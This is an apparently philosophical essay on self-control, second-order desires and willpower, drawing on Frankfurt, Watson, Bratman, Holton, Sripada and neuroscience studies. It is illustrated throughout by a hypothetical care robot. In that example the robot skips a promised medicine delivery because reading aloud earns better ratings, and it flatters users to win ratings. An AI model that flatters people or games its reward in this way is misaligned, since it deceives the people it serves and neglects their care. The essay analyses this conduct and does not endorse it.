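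The care robot shows that arbitration alone can fail to keep a commitment. At ten to five, reading another chapter would use 1 unit of charge and earn a rating of 4, while taking the medicine upstairs would use 2 units and earn nothing. Reading is better for both the battery and the ratings, so adding the values, following the highest one and W-learning all lead to reading. So does a weighted sum, whatever positive weights a learned arbitrator gives the two drives. For the robot to deliver the medicine, something else must bring the promise into the decision, such as a third drive with its own penalty or a filter that blocks the request for another chapter.

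## What would make a regulator second-order, and do people have one?

The care robot delivers the medicine if it has a penalty for breaking its promise or a filter that blocks requests for another chapter. But neither gives it a view on whether good ratings should matter to it. People do seem to have such views about their own drives. Someone who enjoys flattery can wish that she didn't and try not to act on it.

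A person who restrains herself may have a second evaluator, which ranks her drives by a standard that comes from none of them. Or she may have only a control process, which holds back an impulse for the sake of things she already values. A control process can be separate from the drives without setting any goals of its own, so evidence that people have one is not yet evidence that they have a second evaluator.

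### Authority and strength

Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman, made an early case for a second evaluator in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He compared an animal that follows bait into a trap with a man who foresees that a pleasure will ruin him and pursues it anyway. Both follow their strongest impulse, but Butler thought only the man acts against his nature, because human nature ranks reasonable self-love and conscience above the particular passions. Butler wrote that conscience "would absolutely govern the world" if its power matched its authority, but the passions often override it.

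On this view, a regulator can have authority over a drive that defeats it, just as a judge has authority over a defendant who overpowers her and escapes. This is awkward for a designer because summed values and competing bids both measure strength, and it isn't obvious what else in a machine could count as authority.

Harry Frankfurt gave one answer in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Besides wanting things, people want to have certain desires and want certain desires to move them to act. He called this last kind of desire a second-order volition. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* illustrates this with two drug addicts. One craves the drug but wants the craving not to move him to act. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which of his desires moves him. A wanton may still have conflicting desires and can reason well about how to satisfy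 them. Frankfurt counted all young children and non-human animals as wantons, and denied that wantons are persons. *Frankfurt II* calls this a bit stipulative, since an adult without second-order volitions would still seem to be a person.

The care robot is a wanton by this definition. It can plan its whole afternoon around keeping its battery charged and its ratings high, but it has no attitude towards either drive.

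For a robot to have free will in Frankfurt's sense, its second-order volition would have to be able to change which drive controls it, not merely agree with that drive. Frankfurt, as quoted by Pomona College, says that someone lacks this freedom if his will matches his second-order volitions only by "a happy chance". Scanlon describes the willing addict, who is glad of his craving. The addict is morally responsible for taking the drug but lacks free will, because he would have had the same craving if he had hated it.

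### The regress

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is only one more desire. Suppose the unwilling addict's craving has a strength of 7 and his desire not to act on it has a strength of 5. He takes the drug. Frankfurt holds that the weaker desire represents him, but both desires are his. If a third-order desire gives the second-order desire its authority, we can ask what gives the third-order desire its authority, and so on without end.

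Frankfurt first replied that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to one of his desires, so that no further question arises. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes Watson's response that it is "arbitrary" to forbid further ascent. Frankfurt later admitted that his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". He compared making such a commitment to checking a sum, where someone who has added up a column twice can stop without being arbitrary if she is confident that a third check would give the same answer.

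This is a good reply for arithmetic, where an answer is right or wrong whether or not anyone checks it. It applies to desires only if there is also something for the person to get right. In that case, the authority seems to come more from whatever makes the answer right than from the hierarchy.

Frankfurt later proposed that a person identifies with a desire if she is satisfied with it, meaning she has no tendency to change how things stand. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) describes a similar version, in which a desire counts as the agent's own if she has no higher-order aversion to it. Both versions require the absence of an attitude rather than a further attitude, which stops the regress because an absence needs nothing to support it. However, a person may lack this tendency because she is exhausted, and a robot may lack it because its designer left out the machinery for it. Peeters accepts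 that both of Frankfurt's later attempts solve the regress but argues that neither establishes sufficient grounds for personhood.

Watson's own theory doesn't use the hierarchy. He distinguishes what a person values from what she merely desires. In his example, a squash player who has just lost badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, though he sees nothing good about doing so. The player is judging the act, which doesn't require a desire about his desires. Watson's agent therefore has a second way to evaluate actions, but it isn't second-order. A robot could likewise assess its actions by two standards without being able to represent its own drives.

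The theory also has trouble with people who side with a choice they think is worse. Henden (2008) notes in *What is Self-Control?* that Watson later called these "perverse cases". In Henden's example, Joe concludes that he should stay at home because he has to work the next day, but goes out drinking with an old friend because it would be fun. He could have resisted and knew that he should. If Joe wholeheartedly sides with going out, his values don't determine where he stands any better than a second-order desire would.

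### Policies about what counts as a reason

Bratman keeps the higher-order attitude but makes it a policy. A self-governing policy is about which desires to treat as giving reasons when one deliberates, such as giving no weight to a wish for revenge. Its authority comes from connecting a person's decisions and actions over time, what she decided last year with what she decides today and will do next month, rather than from its position above the desire. A third-order policy would be no better at this than a second-order one, so the regress doesn't start. Bratman also requires that the policy not conflict with the person's other self-governing policies.

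The care robot shows how such a policy differs from a competing desire. Suppose the user asks what it thinks of his singing, and flattery would earn a better rating than an honest answer. A high enough rating could outweigh a desire not to flatter, just as it can outweigh the penalty for breaking a promise. A policy of not counting ratings won by flattery doesn't have to outweigh the rating, because it makes flattery worth 0 however high the rating is.

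A designer could get the same answers without the policy by leaving such ratings out of the reward, but then the designer would be deciding in advance which ratings don't count. A self-governing robot would notice that its drive to please leads it to flatter, and would adopt the policy itself.

Watson might reply that the policy still has to be strong enough. If a tempting rating can make the robot abandon the policy, the drive still determines what the robot does. Bratman can accept this, because he only needs the policy to be reasonably stable. But the reply shows that giving a policy authority over deliberation doesn't guarantee that it will control behaviour.

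### Can anything but a drive check a drive?

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that only a contrary impulse can oppose a passion, so nothing above the passions holds them in check. He thought people believe reason restrains them because they hardly feel the calm desires that actually do, such as a settled concern for their own future. He described the strength of mind we admire as calm passions prevailing over violent ones.

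Friedrich Nietzsche went further in *Daybreak* (1881). He listed six ways to fight a drive: avoiding occasions for it, confining it to fixed times, overindulging it until it causes disgust, tying it to a painful thought, directing one's energy elsewhere, and weakening the whole body. He added that wanting to fight the drive at all is not in our power, because the wish comes from a rival drive and the intellect is only that rival's tool.

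Butler could agree with both of them about what happens in the trap, since he never claimed that conscience is stronger than appetite. Second-order desires don't refute Hume either, because a smoker's wish to be free of her craving could be what Hume called a calm passion. Refuting him would require something that restrains a desire without being a desire itself, and willpower is the most likely candidate.

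### Willpower as a separate faculty

Holton defends a separate faculty of willpower in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003). He contrasts three explanations of how a smoker keeps a resolution to quit. On the Humean account, she acts on her strongest desire. On an augmented account, she acts on the strongest of her desires and intentions. On his own account, the outcome also depends on her willpower, which she has to use and which may be strong or weak.

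Holton gives the Humean two ways to explain how a smoker who is trying to quit resists a cigarette. She might have a strong desire to be a resolute person. Or she might believe that she will give up for good if she refuses this cigarette and never will if she accepts it, which resembles Ainslie's bargaining with precedents. Holton thinks that both explanations misdescribe what resisting is like, because the smoker wouldn't have to struggle if she were simply acting on her stronger desire. Experimenters find that people who control their emotions, attention or thoughts show physical signs of effort, such as a faster pulse and higher blood pressure.

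Holton suggests that the effort goes into refusing to reconsider. The smoker can't keep the thought of a cigarette out of her mind, but she can avoid working through the case for smoking one. Similarly, someone asked not to think of the number two will fail, but she can easily avoid doing a long multiplication, because that takes many steps. The smoker may still remind herself of her resolution and her reasons for it, as long as she doesn't suspend the resolution.

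Holton expects the objection that a person must want to use her willpower, so her desires still determine what she does. He answers that a runner's time for a mile depends on how fit she is as well as how much she wants to run fast. Similarly, a weak desire to be resolute may be enough if willpower is strong. This is a sound reply to the claim that the strength of desires explains everything. But willpower in Holton's account is a control process, much like IRMA's filter, and has no role in judging which resolutions are worth keeping.

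According to *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), Holton's later theory treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, a first-order one and a second-order one that protects it from temptation. The paper develops the objection that the second intention is as open to temptation as the first would have been alone. This resembles Watson's complaint, and it suggests that a resolution's protection comes from the mechanism that blocks reconsideration, whatever the order of the intention.

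Henden accepts that willpower is a separate faculty but thinks Holton defines it too narrowly. Someone unexpectedly offered a drink may need willpower to refuse, even though he had made no resolution. A man who has resolved to stay at home and then remembers that tomorrow is a holiday may need willpower to abandon his resolution and get out of his chair. Henden defines willpower as a general ability to make the mental effort that carries a person from deliberation to decision and action when her inclinations resist.

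Defined this way, willpower can serve bad ends. Henden discusses Alfred Mele's example of a boy who joins his friends in breaking into a neighbour's house. The boy thinks he shouldn't, and he is frightened, so he has to steel himself to do it. With less willpower, he might have stayed outside. Mele calls the boy's effort errant self-control. Henden says the boy has willpower but lacks self-control, which requires doing what one believes one has most reason to do.

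### Resisting the strongest desire

Philosophers also disagree about whether restraint is possible at the moment when the opposing desire is strongest. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* sets out the puzzle. If people always try to do what they most want, someone who most wants a biscuit and believes she is free to take it will try to take it. Yet people seem to refuse biscuits in this situation.

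Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith explain self-control without any act of restraint. In their example, Frog and Toad want to eat more biscuits but also want to be healthy. They are disposed to think of biscuits as lumps of fat at such moments, and this thought connects their desire for health with leaving the biscuits alone. The thought occurs to them as if by habit, without any desire producing it. The title of their 1997 reply to Mele, *Synchronic Self-Control is Always Non-Actional*, states their position.

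Mele thinks people can do more than wait for the right thought. His example is Ian, who is watching television when he ought to be painting his shed. If his desire to watch has a strength of 6 and his desire to paint a strength of 4, he will not get up. But he can easily tell himself to get up without interrupting the programme, so a much weaker desire is enough for that. He gives the order and starts to think about how surprised his wife will be. His desire to paint rises to 7, and he goes out to the shed. At every step he did what he most wanted. Mele (1998) defended this active kind of restraint against Kennett and Smith and argued that their solution is problematic.

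Henden agrees with Mele that restraint is active. A thought of diseased lungs may simply occur to someone who craves a cigarette, but keeping her attention on it takes effort, and making an effort is something she does.

Neither solution explains restraint that lasts while the desire stays strongest. Sripada (2012), in *How is Willpower Possible?*, objects that both put overly strict limits on what willpower could be. In one of his examples, a man terrified of a Labrador sniffing at his feet sits still for several minutes. On his account, the mind has a deliberative system and an emotional one, and only the deliberative system can start a process that blocks the other's desires. A weak judgment can then stop a strong fear because the blocking process supplies the force, just as a light foot on the brake can stop a lorry.

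*Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* replies that a theory with two systems also needs a rule for deciding between them. It argues that computational and neuroscientific models support a winner-takes-all rule, under which a person always acts on whatever is strongest when the competition ends. On this rule, she can control a very strong desire but not her strongest one, so any restraint has to happen before the competition ends.

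Much of this dispute depends on what "strongest" means. If the strongest desire is by definition the one that produces the action, nobody can resist it. If it is the one that feels most intense, or that would have won without interference, people can resist it in any of the ways described. Frog and Toad's habit of thought and Ian's order to himself require no second evaluator. A reinforcement learner could acquire the habit as an association and the order as an internal action that changes what it attends to next. Sripada's divided mind comes closer to having a second evaluator, because the deliberative system makes its own judgments and only that system can operate the brake.

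### Small acts of control

In *The atoms of self-control*, Sripada (2021) looks more closely at the brake, starting with laboratory tasks that set an automatic response against an instruction. In the Stroop task, people see the word "red" in blue ink and have to name the ink color. After hundreds of trials, they still feel a pull to read the word. Sripada calls this pull a response pulse. It lasts a fraction of a second, arises regardless of the person's goals, and leads to the response unless something stops it.

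People can stop a pulse by inhibiting a movement, redirecting attention, or suppressing a memory or thought. Sripada defines self-control as a skilled sequence of these small acts. One of his examples is a man whose boss has humiliated him in a meeting. Back at his desk, he keeps noticing his colleagues' voices, replaying the scene and imagining what he could say to his boss. He can't switch off the anger, just as people in the Stroop task can't switch off their ability to read. But he can turn his attention back to his work each time it wanders, and he can try to see the meeting differently, which may weaken the anger at its source.

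The definition excludes some ways of overcoming a desire. In another of his examples, a woman with claustrophobia wants to enter a crowded theatre for her son's sake. She is even more afraid of clowns, so she hires one to chase her in. She gets the result she judged best, but nobody would say she had controlled herself. Precommitment does not count for the same reason.

Conflict of this kind doesn't require two sets of aims. Sripada explains that the mechanisms behind response pulses lack direct access to working memory, where people hold the experimenter's instructions. The reading habit continues because it isn't sensitive to those instructions, and it serves no competing aim. Emotions come closer to a separate standard. Someone who believes that flying is safe can still react to a flight as a threat, so their quick appraisal of the flight conflicts with their considered belief.

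The evidence from individual differences is mixed. People with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, who often have trouble with self-control, score substantially lower on several of these tasks in large meta-analyses. Among people without psychiatric disorders, performance on the tasks correlates modestly with other measures of self-control. Sripada suggests that the tasks are too easy to separate ordinary people. That is plausible, but it makes his prediction harder to test.

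In his account, executive mechanisms can block response pulses, but no higher structure can block the executive mechanisms, so the regress ends with them. This explains how the machinery is arranged but leaves Butler's question open, because the last part in a chain of control needn't have any special authority.

### The expected value of control

Something still has to determine when to apply the brake and how hard. Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen (2013) proposed a rule in *The Expected Value of Control*. The brain estimates, for each possible control signal,

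EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal),

and selects the signal with the highest result. A signal specifies what to control and how strongly. The value of an outcome includes its immediate reward and, with a discount, the best EVC available afterwards.

Suppose a woman is trying to finish a report with her phone beside her, and that failing to finish is worth 0. Made-up numbers show how the rule works:

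| Control | Chance of finishing | Cost | EVC if the report is worth 10 | EVC if it is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.30 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| moderate | 0.70 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| strong | 0.85 | 4 | 4.5 | 13 |

She exerts moderate control for the less valuable report and strong control for the more valuable one. If tiredness triples the costs and the report is worth 10, moderate control is worth 7 − 6 = 1 and strong control is worth 8.5 − 12 = −3.5, so she exerts no control and probably picks up the phone.

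This control process serves a single value. The formula puts benefits and costs on one scale and has the same structure as an action's value in reinforcement learning, except that the actions are internal. If the theory is right, human self-control is good evidence that a reward maximiser can benefit from a separate control mechanism, but it is not evidence that the mechanism needs its own aims.

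In *The skill of self-control*, Bermúdez (2021) argues that the theory leaves out the agent. If automatic calculations select and run every strategy, he says, a person controls herself only as a passenger controls a self-driving car after entering the destination. He thinks the skill of choosing and monitoring tactics, which he described in reply to Ainslie, requires a quick form of conscious reasoning that draws on images and feelings as well as stated reasons.

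In Walter Mischel's experiments, children could eat one marshmallow at once or wait for two. Bermúdez reports that children told to think about how chewy and sweet the marshmallow was waited less than 5 minutes on average, while those told to think of it as a fluffy cloud waited 13 minutes and those told to imagine it as a picture waited 17. The rewards were the same, so the instructions must have changed how the children dealt with the temptation. This counts against a fixed supply of willpower as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that they had a second evaluator.

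Bermúdez also concludes that people who are good at resisting temptation learn to avoid it, and so seldom need to resist. Researchers continue to move away from treating self-control as a fixed capacity. World Wide's *self-control* page lists a September 2026 talk by psychologist Yuko Munakata on evidence that experience, effort and expected benefit influence when people engage control. That evidence fits a theory that people exert control when it seems worthwhile.

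### Does willpower run out?

Holton's strongest evidence for a separate faculty came from research on ego depletion, the idea that using willpower on one task leaves less of it for the next. In the best-known experiment, published by Roy Baumeister and colleagues in 1998, hungry students sat in front of chocolate and radishes. Those who could eat only the radishes later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those who ate chocolate lasted about 19. Holton argued that a shared faculty explains such results better than coincidental changes in unrelated desires and resolutions.

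Large replications have undermined this argument. A 2010 meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories with the same procedure and found an effect of 0.04, which was indistinguishable from zero. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) ran another test with 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found an effect of 0.06. Learning and the Brain reports that critics worry researchers left failed replications unpublished, so the many earlier successes don't settle the matter.

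The replications used short laboratory tasks, so they don't show that people resist temptation as well after a twelve-hour shift as before it. Holton also has evidence that doesn't depend on depletion. Reformed alcoholics relapse more often when they are tired, anxious or depressed, and these states weaken all of a person's resolutions at once. A general rise in the difficulty of control would explain this equally well, as the example of the unfinished report shows. Even a reliable depletion effect would show only that control is limited, and a limited capacity need not represent what it is used to control.

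### Two systems or one value signal

Brain scans might show a second evaluator more directly. McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004), in *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards*, scanned 14 people while they chose between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later, with sums from $5 to $40 and delays of up to six weeks. Several areas that respond to reward, including the ventral striatum, were more active when one of the sums was available that day. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex responded to all the choices and were relatively more active when people chose to wait. McClure and colleagues concluded that an impatient system competes with a patient one.

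An immediate reward is also worth more to most people than a delayed one, so the first set of areas might respond to value rather than immediacy. *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice* (Kable and Glimcher, 2007) reports a test of this. Kable and Glimcher offered people $20 now or a larger sum later, varying only the later sum and its delay. They used each person's choices to estimate how steeply that person discounted delayed rewards. Under Ainslie's hyperbolic formula, $40 in 30 days is worth $30.77 to someone with a discount rate *k* of 0.01 per day, who waits for it. It is worth $16 to someone with a *k* of 0.05, who takes the $20.

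Activity in the ventral striatum and two other areas followed these personal values. If the areas belonged to an impatient system, their response to a delayed reward should have fallen more steeply with delay than the person's choices implied, but it didn't. Kable and Glimcher's design is the better test because it separates value from immediacy. It supports a single value signal at the point of choice, but it can't show that only one evaluator contributed to that signal, since an arbitrator that adds up the values of several drives can also produce one total.

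In *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009) studied how restraint enters such a signal. They scanned 37 dieters, who rated foods for taste and health and then chose between each food and a neutral one. Based on these choices, the researchers classed 19 as self-controllers and 18 as non-self-controllers. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) matched the value that people's choices gave to the food. This activity reflected both health and taste in the self-controllers, but only taste in the others. An area in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when people restrained themselves, and seemed to influence the vmPFC.

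Suppose a dieter values each food by a weighted sum of its taste and health scores. A chocolate bar scores 2 for taste and −2 for health, and the neutral food scores 0 on both. If taste has a weight of 1 and health has a weight of 0, the bar is worth 2 and she takes it. If the weight on health is 1.5 instead, the bar is worth 2 − 3 = −1 and she refuses it. In this model, restraint changes the weights used to calculate a single value rather than overruling that value from outside.

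Of the three experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence of a distinct control process, though the scans show which areas were active together, not whether one caused activity in another. The self-controllers may also simply have cared more about health. A view about how much taste ought to matter could set the weight on health, but so could a plain desire for health.

None of these experiments can distinguish a second-order attitude from a competing first-order desire. Two dieters might refuse the same chocolate, one because she wishes she didn't like it and the other because she prefers to lose weight, though she is happy to like it. A test would have to compare people whose desires for taste and health are equally strong but who differ in whether they endorse the craving. If endorsement affected their choices, that would be evidence for an attitude of the kind Frankfurt described.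 A defender of Hume could still call the attitude a calm desire, so the experiment could show that second-order attitudes affect behaviour, but not that they have authority.

### A robot that judges its own drives

Suppose the care robot can set the weight *w*, from 0 to 1, that its ratings have in its decisions. If it picks the *w* that brings it the most charge and ratings in the long run, it is only managing its drives to satisfy them better. For example, it might lower *w* on Monday because a user who catches it flattering him will give it worse ratings all week. As in the expected value of control, the robot has one value and adjusts its restraint to serve that value.

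The robot would have a second-order attitude if it set *w* by a standard that the ratings don't determine, such as whether the user would still give the rating if he knew how the robot had earned it. To do this, the robot would need to represent its own drives and how they affect its behavior. As before, the designer could instead write the standard into the reward. But a second level might help if the robot learns new drives after it leaves the factory. A standard for judging drives could then apply to an unforeseen liking for compliments, which a list of ratings to exclude would not cover.

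The robot could also resolve a conflict between its standard and its drives by changing the standard. *It's Easy Being Free* points out that someone whose second-order volitions clash with her first-order ones can revise the second-order ones to fit. This may even be more rational, since second-order volitions arguably respond better to reasons. People readily change their view of themselves when they face such a clash. A smoker, for example, can end her conflict without quitting by deciding that she doesn't mind being a smoker.

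If the robot judges such revisions by the ratings they bring, it will drop its standard as soon as flattery raises its ratings, just as it lowered the flag that recorded its promise. If it judges them by the standard itself, it protects the standard from the ratings, but it also protects any mistake in the standard. Suppose the designer meant to rule out flattery but wrote a standard that rules out all praise. The user plays a piano piece without a wrong note for the first time in his life and asks how it went. The robot considers whether praise should count for more, but it rejects the change because its standard rules out praise, so it says nothing to the user.
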